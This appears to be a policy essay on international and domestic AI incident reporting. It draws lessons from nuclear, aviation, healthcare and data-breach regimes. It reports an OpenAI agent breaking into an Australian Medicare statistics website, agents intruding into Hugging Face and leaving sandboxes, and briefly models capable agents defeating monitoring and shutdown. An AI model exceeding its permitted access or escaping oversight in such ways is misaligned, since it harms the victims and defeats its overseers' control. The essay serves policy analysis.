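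Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but lets them share it with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could therefore warn a partner government about an incident that a developer had reported to it, though Article 78 does not require it to do so. Without an agreement, the office would have to leave out anything confidential.

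### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies signed a joint declaration on AI safety, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories stated that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in his talks on AI in Paris had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

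The signatories promised to share such alerts, but they set no deadline and did not agree on which incidents require an alert. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks enforcement. The Early Notification Convention has no penalties either. The more important difference is that the Convention defines the event that creates the duty to notify.

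According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The United States and China did not sign, so the governments with authority over most frontier developers have made no commitments under the Call. It remains open to new signatories.

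Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Convention took less than half that time, but its drafters started from completed guidelines and agreed on what they were trying to detect.

### The Medicare breach

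Australia's experience in 2026 shows what happens without such an arrangement. In June, an agent that OpenAI was training for internal use was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data.

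Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
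| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the UN General Assembly | 96 |

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). OpenAI later apologised and explained that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, other personal information or passwords.

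OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 days, until it searched billions of past agent runs. It then waited another 29 days to tell Australia. It wrote at 2.42 a.m. Australian time to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. The agency checked that inbox once a day and treated the message as a tip about a "vulnerability". The government then took more than a week to inform its senior officials. A contact point of the kind that the Convention requires could have prevented most of that last delay, but it would not have shortened the first 83 days.

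A treaty copied from the Convention might not have required a notice. The breach crossed a border, but the agent read program files and settings, not medical records, so a government could argue that the breach had no real significance for Australia. The American government would also have had to know about the breach, and no federal law clearly required OpenAI to report it. A duty that binds only governments is of little use if a developer can lawfully withhold incidents from its own government.

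Questions like those in the health regulations would have led to a notice, because two yes answers are enough. The event was probably not serious, since the damage was limited. But it was unusual, as the first incident of its kind in Australia, and there was an obvious risk of similar events elsewhere, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks later.

The criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose would also have required at least an alert. An agent that hacks a government website while doing research has arguably escaped its developer's control, which would require immediate escalation. If officials disagreed that it had escaped control, the breach would still count as a near miss because it revealed a weakness that threatened other countries.

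None of the existing international arrangements would have changed much. OpenAI has signed the Paris Call, but neither Australia nor the United States has. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such events. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the incident before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. Australia got an explanation because it has a parliament that could ask for one and a market OpenAI wants to keep, whereas a smaller country might have received only the email.

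### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident from more than 1,000 kilometres away, but few AI failures leave anything that a foreign government can measure. Services Australia apparently did not notice the break-in on its own website for 83 days. Hugging Face noticed the agents on its servers but could not tell whose they were. Gomez and colleagues describe this as a "detection asymmetry" in which developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger forming but have the least incentive to report it.

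If a government hides a nuclear release, its neighbours' instruments may detect it, although nobody may be able to prove where it came from, as with the ruthenium. A government or company that hides an AI incident is much less likely to be caught, so a treaty's duty to notify would need some other check, such as inspections, protection for employees who speak out, or searches of developers' logs by outsiders. The World Internet Conference also suggests minimum rules for identifying agents and tracing what they do. Only about a third of the countries it assessed had stable arrangements for this. A reliable identifier on every agent would at least let a victim find out whom to contact, though an agent trying to avoid detection might remove it.

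Private ownership, often cited as another difference between AI and nuclear power, is less of an obstacle than it seems. A private company ran Fukushima Daiichi, and the Convention made Japan responsible for reporting the accident. This arrangement could work because Japan licensed the plant, knew where it was and required the operator to report. Many governments have no comparable licensing, location records or reporting requirements for AI.

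It is also less clear which government should send the notice than it is for a nuclear accident, which has an exact location. Suppose a company in Brazil uses an American model on servers in Ireland, and its agent damages a bank in Kenya. A treaty would have to choose one of these four countries or require more than one notice. If the model's weights are public, its developer may never learn of the incident, and the duty could fall only on the user's country. A flaw in a widely used model also puts its users everywhere at risk at once, whereas the wind determines who is at risk from a nuclear accident.

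Secrecy is also a harder problem for AI. Knowing the height of a radioactive plume doesn't help an attacker, but OpenAI's email to Services Australia described how its agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password. If the company had sent that description to 136 governments before the agency repaired the site, someone might have used it. Security researchers already handle this problem by telling a system's owner first and publishing the details after a repair. Similarly, an AI notice could first give other countries a short warning that leaves out the method, then provide the details after the repair.

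That would not help with secrets that governments want to keep for other reasons. A country whose leading developer has lost its model weights to a foreign spy may not want its rivals to know. Military uses raise the same difficulty, and most proposals leave them out, much as the Convention left out weapons. The voluntary pledge of 1986 is somewhat encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union both made it during the Cold War. But each knew that fallout could reach its own territory and that its instruments could detect it.

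For incidents like the Medicare breach, the quickest remedy may be direct notice from the developer rather than notice between governments. A treaty could oblige each country to make its developers contact the victim and the national contact point in the victim's country within a day or two of discovery. The developer's own government would receive a copy and decide whom else to warn. Under such a rule, Australia would have heard by the middle of August, although it would still have depended on OpenAI to find the breach.

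## Whether developers report and whether anyone learns from it

A duty to warn Australia directly would have helped only if OpenAI had found the Medicare breach, admitted it, explained how the agent got in and reached someone who could repair the website. Every reporting system depends on the same four steps: someone detects the event, the organisation decides to report it, the report explains the cause, and someone who can act reads it.

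American hospitals record only some of the events that harm patients, investigate fewer and make changes after fewer still. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 events that had harmed them. In 2023 it asked the hospitals how they had handled 266 of these. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had recorded 94 and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded the rest. The inspector general had enough detail to follow up 48 of the recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11. If those 48 were typical of recorded events, then for every 100 harmful events the hospitals recorded 35, investigated about 12 and made changes after about 8.

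### Noticing that something happened

Hospital staff often knew about the events they failed to record. In 46% of the missed cases they did not consider the event harmful, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this failure to narrow definitions of harm. Severe events were no more likely to be recorded than temporary ones, so a regulator can't assume it will learn of the worst cases without looking for them.

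Companies can also miss an event. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American hardware chain Home Depot over several months, and the company apparently learned of it when the journalist Brian Krebs published the story. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare breach only when it searched its old agent runs. Customers might notice sooner, but they tend to complain to the seller. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A person harmed by an AI agent will probably complain to the company that sold it, which may not be the company that trained the model.

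Even people who recognize a near miss may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The lucky manager scored about as well as the successful one, and far better than the one whose mission failed. In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but told only one about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier option more often.

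A near miss can be evidence that a system is sturdier than people thought, so growing bolder after one isn't always a mistake. But the participants seemed to feel safer without having lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Their decisions were simulated, and someone responsible for a real spacecraft might be more careful. Still, developers could react the same way when an agent leaves its sandbox and does no damage. When agents crashed OpenAI's package service in July 2026, staff repaired it and let testing resume. An incident form could counter this tendency by having developers describe what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed.

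### Persuading people to report

Civil aviation has the best-known answer to the second problem. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system, and NASA, which has no power over airlines, has run it since April 1976.

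A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

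NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original report. It now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months, up from about 400 a month in the early days. Those figures show that people in aviation trust the system, but they do not measure how much safer it made flying. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented.

The model has not worked as well for American railways. NASA runs a confidential scheme for them with similar promises, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. The FAA also runs some of its voluntary schemes in partnership with trade unions, which barely exist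 in the AI industry.

After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which circulates lessons from events at one plant to the others and sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The grades are confidential, so outsiders can't easily measure how well this pressure works. It did not prevent acid from eating a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a member plant.

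Nuclear companies had a strong reason to police one another, because an accident at any plant could have ended public support for all of them. AI developers share some of that interest. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics the public will blame responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible one. So few companies train frontier models that their safety staff could meet in one room. But AI developers compete for customers, so one that described a weakness would be revealing it to its competitors, whereas most of INPO's members sold electricity in separate territories when it began.

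### What compulsory disclosure changed

Data breach laws are one case where the effect of compulsory reporting has been measured. By the end of 2009, 45 US states required companies to notify people whose personal information they had lost. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity theft in each state before and after its law, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The study controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. The laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity theft, so the laws reduced the total by roughly 2%.

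Romanosky and colleagues counted thefts rather than breaches because a law requiring companies to disclose breaches raises the recorded number even if security is improving. For the same reason, the number of reports is a misleading measure of how well an AI reporting law works.

A breach notification law can let customers protect themselves, for example by cancelling their cards, and it can push companies to improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of telling customers about a breach. Confidential reports to a state agency can't alert the people affected, so an AI law modelled on California's would have to rely on developers improving safety to avoid having to report.

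Embarrassment may be a weak incentive. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tracked sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks around the disclosure of the stolen cards. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with the other 114, reasoning that angry customers could leave only where they had somewhere else to shop. They found no evidence that the stores near a Lowe's lost revenue. The sales estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that allows a relative fall of about 16%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study also covers only one company over a few months.

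Telling a regulator may matter more than telling customers. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* compares state laws by their provisions. According to Wei and Heim, states that required companies to report breaches to the attorney general had 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints on average. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to stay silent even when thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

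### Punishment and candour

The case for leniency is strongest for individuals who make honest mistakes. A pilot who misreads an instruction often knows something that no instrument recorded, and fining that pilot would discourage others from sharing what they know. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more willing to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Punishing someone for a near miss also looks unfair, because nobody was hurt.

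The case for punishment is strongest for companies. A company can weigh the harm a report would do it against the chance of being caught, and it will often stay silent if there is no penalty for doing so. Even a legal duty may not be enough if nobody enforces it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found, in a small sample, that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report, and 7 of the 79 that they could report voluntarily. Victims also have a claim to see somebody held responsible, which full immunity would deny them.

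The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an AI law could treat engineers and companies differently. An engineer who promptly reports her own error could keep her job and face no penalty, while her employer could be fined for hiding the event. Immunity for the company is harder to justify, because a company that could erase any penalty by reporting within a deadline might take risks it would otherwise avoid. The FAA's conditions guard against that by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders. A similar rule for AI companies could lower the fine, but not remove it, when a company reports promptly.

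### Explaining the cause

A company can comply with a reporting duty and still reveal very little. When the American road safety agency asked carmakers for documents on safety defects under an unclear rule, some denied that the defects existed or answered in misleading language. One of them later recalled its cars for the fault the agency had identified. Vague questions make this easier, and California's form is vague, since it requires only a short description of the incident and not its cause.

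Wei and Heim note that companies expecting litigation sometimes keep fewer records so that a claimant's lawyers will have less to find, which can leave less evidence for an incident report. Families of chatbot users have already sued AI developers over deaths, and a candid account of why a safeguard failed would help the claimants' lawyers in such cases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that a reporting policy would be unlikely to succeed if it opened the way to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replied that a company that had learned from reported incidents could use the record to show it had acted reasonably.

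Both may be right about different companies, because the record helps a developer that acted on a warning and hurts one that ignored it. The law could stop claimants from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying logs, provided that it also required the developer to keep those logs. Without that requirement, protecting the report would benefit the developer but not the public.

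An independent investigator can find causes that the company missed or chose not to disclose. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) discovered the United near miss while investigating the TWA crash. Companies have a reason to cooperate with the board because it can't punish anyone and lets them take part in its inquiries, along with outside experts. Dixon and Frase recommend a similar agency for serious AI incidents.

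### Reading reports and acting on them

At NASA, two analysts look at each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They can telephone the reporter with questions, and they combine several reports of one event into a single record. Since 1976 they have received over 2.3 million reports and sent about 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts lead to modest repairs. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could not easily see in bad weather.

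NASA can't order anyone to act, so the system works only because the FAA and the airports respond. In California, Cal OES can't order a fix either, and LawAI, a legal think tank, notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law. LawAI adds that both offices need specialist expertise to evaluate incidents.

There should be few enough reports for a handful of good engineers to read them all, because there are few frontier developers and the law defines an incident narrowly. But the engineers would have to understand how an agent deceived a monitor or escaped a sandbox, and AI companies pay engineers who can do that far more than a state emergency office usually can. California could borrow experts from a university or share a team with New York and Illinois. Sharing a team would also limit duplication,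 which has been a problem in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements.

Wei and Heim report that regulators also sometimes avoid asking for incident reports, because a long list of failures reflects badly on their supervision. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less reason to avoid asking.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. They compare systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column shows how their scheme applies to California's law.

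| Choice | Options | What the industries show | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems manage both | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, others | The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary schemes for different groups of workers | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not cover both safety and rights | Safety and security |
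| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Manufacturers' compulsory reports make up about 90% of the main US database on drugs and medical devices | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals fear exposure, while company reports are usually open or confidential | Confidential |
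| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Reports need investigation and follow-up before anyone learns from them | Review and an annual summary |

Wei and Heim's comparison is better at showing which choices fit together than which ones prevent accidents, because they chose industries with well-developed reporting and did not weigh costs against benefits. Their clearest lesson for AI is to combine compulsory reports of severe harm with voluntary channels for near misses and known flaws. Jeanmarie suggests a similar split for a federal database. But the railway scheme's record casts doubt on a purely voluntary channel for AI near misses, at least while developers see each other mainly as rivals.

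### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

Publicity can change behaviour when it lets people compare companies. Romanosky and colleagues cite research that found that after restaurants had to display hygiene grades, they became cleaner and fewer people caught food poisoning. They also cite a study of American factories that had to disclose their toxic emissions, which found that the companies whose share prices fell most afterwards cut their emissions most. Open reports would also let independent researchers check a developer's explanation and let other companies look for the same fault.

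There are good reasons for secrecy too. An open report can help intruders and may show rivals how a developer trains its models. People also write more frankly when they don't expect their words to be published. But Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, argued to Bloomberg Government that when a company hides a breach, only the attackers know about it.

NASA publishes anonymised reports of aviation incidents in a database that anyone can search, and users have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006. Anonymity works there because thousands of pilots might have written any given report. It would work less well for AI companies, since in January 2026 LawAI could identify only two publicly known developers above California's computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. An AI register might do better to name the company, protect the individual engineer and withhold technical details until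 the flaw is fixed. Companies would dislike being named, but if reporting were compulsory, the regulator would not depend on their goodwill.

### Employees who speak out

If a developer detects an incident and says nothing, its staff may be the only people who know. SB 53 therefore protects some of them from retaliation. According to LawAI, any employee can tell a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. A smaller group of "covered employees", whose jobs include dealing with the risk of such incidents, can also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken.

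The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, read the law more strictly, as giving staff almost no protection before harm occurs. LawAI's reading seems more accurate for breaches of the law, because California's general protection for employees still applies. Other dangers must meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, a very high threshold that a risk of 49 deaths would not reach.

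SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also limits its whistleblower protection. If an engineer saw an agent reach the internet without permission, as OpenAI's staff did in May 2026, the company would probably not have to report it. The engineer could then rely on SB 53 only by showing that the company had broken another duty, such as the duty to follow its own published safety framework, or by arguing that there was a real danger of catastrophe.

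Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The Public Press found that an earlier draft covered them and that legislators removed them in the last weeks of the session. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that some people would misuse the protection if too many could claim it and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. That concern is more persuasive for leaks to the press, which SB 53 does not expressly protect anyway, than for private reports to the Attorney General. Companies in the aviation, car and railway industries also have trade secrets, yet federal laws in those industries protect contractors and cover reports of any safety hazard.

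An employee who loses a job over a report can sue, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long and expensive lawsuits, partly because the remedies are unclear. Much of an AI researcher's pay may also be in company shares. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate hearing that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. SB 53 does not mention that kind of pressure.

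Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update an employee who reports a concern every month and inform the board every quarter. The channel could settle some problems before they reach the state, but nothing expressly stops a company from trying to work out who complained, which might not take long in a small safety team. An employee who goes outside the company instead sends a warning about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority, while the developer sends its incident reports to Cal OES. Unless the two California offices compare what they receive, neither may notice that an employee's account contradicts the company's.

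## Whether reported incidents would tighten AI rules step by step

Even if developers report incidents honestly and officials understand the reports, the rules may not change. Somebody has to turn the reports into a rule, and the rule has to last. This matters most to people who expect AI to become so dangerous that countries will have to control it jointly, because it is hard to see what would lead countries to agree to joint control.

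### The severity dilemma

Under joint control, governments would accept binding limits on the most capable AI and let outsiders check their compliance. Many people who want such limits expect governments to agree to them only after a shock. But a small AI catastrophe may change nothing, and one large enough to force countries into joint control may be too large to recover from.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down in time. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist made a pathogen with AI's help, developers could reply that they needed to build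 better AI quickly to defend against the next one. The supplement uses COVID-19 as a historical example. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, but the possibility did not lead governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses.

*If Anyone Builds It* also predicted in 2025 that people would treat each slightly bolder escape by an AI as old news. That has not happened so far. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, yet it led to lawsuits and legislative hearings. The prediction could still come true if such intrusions become routine.

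*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of a race to build AI that matches humans at most tasks. A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose that the winner of the race gains *W*, the loser gains *S*, and a disaster would cost each of them *D*. If the probability of disaster, *p*, is the same whoever wins, the payoffs are:

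winner: *W* − *pD*

loser: *S* − *pD*

The advantage of winning is *W* − *S* because *D* cancels out, so an incident that convinces both developers that a disaster would be worse than they thought gives neither a reason to slow down. Such an incident can even speed them up. If a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins, the advantage of winning becomes *W* − *S* + 0.1*D*, which grows as *D* grows.

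The one exception in the model is a warning severe enough to make governments hold developers liable for the harm they cause. Such a warning could slow the race because the developer responsible would bear more of the cost. The result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing, since a developer that can profit well from second place has more reason to wait.

Nuclear history suggests the dilemma is even harder than it looks. Chernobyl was a mid-sized disaster by these standards, since it contaminated several countries but left them able to respond. It led to a notification treaty in five months, but not to joint control of reactors. The best-known plan for joint control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. It followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki but still failed because the United States and the Soviet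 Union could not agree on terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that proposals for a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research would face some of the same obstacles. Nobody knows whether any AI disaster would overcome those obstacles, or how severe it would have to be.

### The argument for a way between

Reporting might avoid the need for one decisive shock. If small incidents each tightened the rules a little, countries could eventually reach strict control without a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena hope for something like this, since they expect future incidents to settle some factual disputes and help politicians agree. The argument has seven premises:

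1. Harmful events come small before they come large.
2. Reports reveal the small ones.
3. Investigators can trace them to causes that rules can address.
4. Governments then tighten the rules.
5. The tightening holds.
6. It spreads across borders.
7. All this happens faster than the technology changes.

An argument that depends on seven premises is fragile. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 21%. But the argument can be partly wrong and still be useful. For example, a rule that never spreads beyond California may still prevent accidents at companies based there.

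### Small events before large ones

The history of nuclear power supports the first premise well. A similar incident at Davis-Besse preceded the Three Mile Island accident, and the two larger accidents had precursors too. In 1983, engineers testing a Chernobyl-type reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should reduce the reactor's power, could briefly increase it. The designers knew of the fault, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. The same effect contributed to the explosion there three years later.

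In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment, and France then strengthened its plants' flood defences. In 2008 the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. It gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

There were warnings before all three accidents, but the right people either did not receive them or were not convinced in time. A good reporting system can help get warnings to the right people, but it does much less to convince them.

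Warnings are common in nuclear power partly because a plant has several safeguards that fail for mostly separate reasons. AI may produce fewer warnings for each disaster. Suppose an agent has escaped its sandbox and the only remaining safeguards are monitoring and shutdown, either of which can stop it. If each fails independently one time in ten, exactly one will fail in 18% of escapes and both in 1%, so a regulator would see 18 serious warnings for each disaster. Now suppose the agent is capable enough to defeat each safeguard nine times in ten. Exactly one will still fail in 18% of escapes, but both will fail in 81%, so the regulator would see only two warnings for every nine disasters.

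These numbers are invented, but they show why people may have only a limited time to learn from small failures. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into another company but carelessly left a long trail of messages, and future agents may leave less evidence.

### Tracing the cause

If Anyone Builds It doubts that AI developers can learn from failures as engineers do. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

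This objection is strong against rules meant to make models behave well, but weaker against rules about the safeguards around them. Even without a complete account of why OpenAI's agents tried to leave their sandbox, people can see that the package service had flaws, that monitoring was too slow and that staff did not pass on a warning in May. The Kemeny commission likewise blamed the Three Mile Island accident largely on training, procedures and management, and the NRC could write rules about all three. Rules about safeguards would help less if agents became able to defeat any sandbox people can build.

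### What governments changed after the accidents

Governments did tighten nuclear rules after each of the three accidents, and did so most firmly within their own borders.

| Accident | Main national changes | Main international changes | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans | The IAEA began voluntary safety reviews of plants | The NRC kept its five commissioners, although the Kemeny commission wanted a single head |
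| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet engineers modified other reactors of the same type | Treaties on notification and assistance, then the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 | Ukraine ran another reactor at Chernobyl until December 2000 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Japan shut down its reactors for review and set up a more independent regulator | A voluntary IAEA action plan and a declaration of principles in 2015 | The Convention on Nuclear Safety |

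The Convention on Nuclear Safety came closest to setting international rules for running civil reactors. Governments that join must keep their regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. They must also review the safety of their plants and plan to shut down any they cannot bring up to standard, but they may consider their energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the shutdown date. Every three years the members submit reports and question one another about them. The Convention provides for no international inspectors or penalties.

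Other pressures sometimes worked better than the treaty. The EU made closing Ignalina's two Chernobyl-type reactors a condition of Lithuania's membership, and the second one closed in 2009. The treaty alone would probably not have achieved that, because Lithuania got most of its electricity from the plant.

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the Convention on Nuclear Safety stricter. Countries would have had to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit any release that could contaminate land for years. They would also have had to look for improvements to existing plants that served the same aim. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference in Vienna failed to reach consensus on the amendment. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. American officials argued that only some countries would ratify an amendment, leaving members with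 different obligations. The conference instead adopted the principles as a non-binding declaration.

The EU had already put a similar requirement into its own law in 2014. The tightening therefore spread among countries that shared a legislature and courts, but not beyond them. A country can also decide that an accident elsewhere has little relevance to its own rules. After Chernobyl, the NRC concluded that its rules needed no immediate changes, mainly because American reactors had a different design. AI developers could likewise argue that an incident involving a rival's model has little relevance to their own because the models differ.

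No accident has led to international control of civil reactors. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the agency cannot close an unsafe plant. Governments accepted those inspections because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. They might also accept AI inspections if they came to see advanced AI as a weapon, but accident reports would have little influence on that decision.

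### How the rules loosened

Many of the institutions created as nuclear rules tightened have lasted, including the NRC's 24-hour duty officer, the industry's own inspections and the Early Notification Convention. Detailed requirements have been easier to weaken.

The NRC made further tightening harder in 1985, when it revised its backfit rule, which governs new demands on existing plants. A court struck the revision down in 1987, and the agency reissued it the next year with clearer limits. Under the rule, NRC staff must normally show that a change would bring a "substantial increase" in protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. They need not show this if the change is necessary for adequate protection or to make a plant comply with existing rules. The rule does not apply in the same way to relaxations, so the agency can now often remove a requirement more easily than it can add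 one.

The response to Fukushima shows this. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to obtain portable pumps and generators for extreme emergencies. Its staff later proposed a permanent rule that would also have made plants protect that equipment against updated estimates of floods and earthquakes. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement. Japan has loosened its rules as well. After the accident it limited most reactors to 60 years of operation, but a 2023 law lets their owners exclude years spent shut down.

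In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC. The order gave the agency 18 months to finish revising its regulations and at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also required the agency to reconsider how it estimates the danger of low doses of radiation. Trump wanted to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050 and complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The NRC's 2026 proposals to loosen its requirements followed this order.

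These reversals came as memories of the last accident faded and demand for electricity grew, and no new evidence about accidents forced them. A reporting system could counter this forgetting by regularly reminding people what can go wrong. But a long series of reports of harmless incidents may also persuade officials that the rules are stricter than necessary.

### Did the tightening cost too much?

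The nuclear industry and its supporters have long complained of "regulatory ratcheting". The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constant rule changes had roughly quadrupled the cost of an American plant, after allowing for inflation. Builders had to tear out finished work to meet new requirements, and interest on their loans mounted while they waited. Cohen thought the changes made the public no safer, because utilities that could not afford a reactor burned coal, and air pollution from coal kills many more people than nuclear power does.

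A rule that makes a fairly safe technology expensive can increase total harm by driving people to a more dangerous one. But safety rules were only part of the reason nuclear construction costs rose. American costs were already climbing before Three Mile Island, and later research also attributes the increase to falling productivity on building sites. South Korea reported falling costs when it built the same designs repeatedly.

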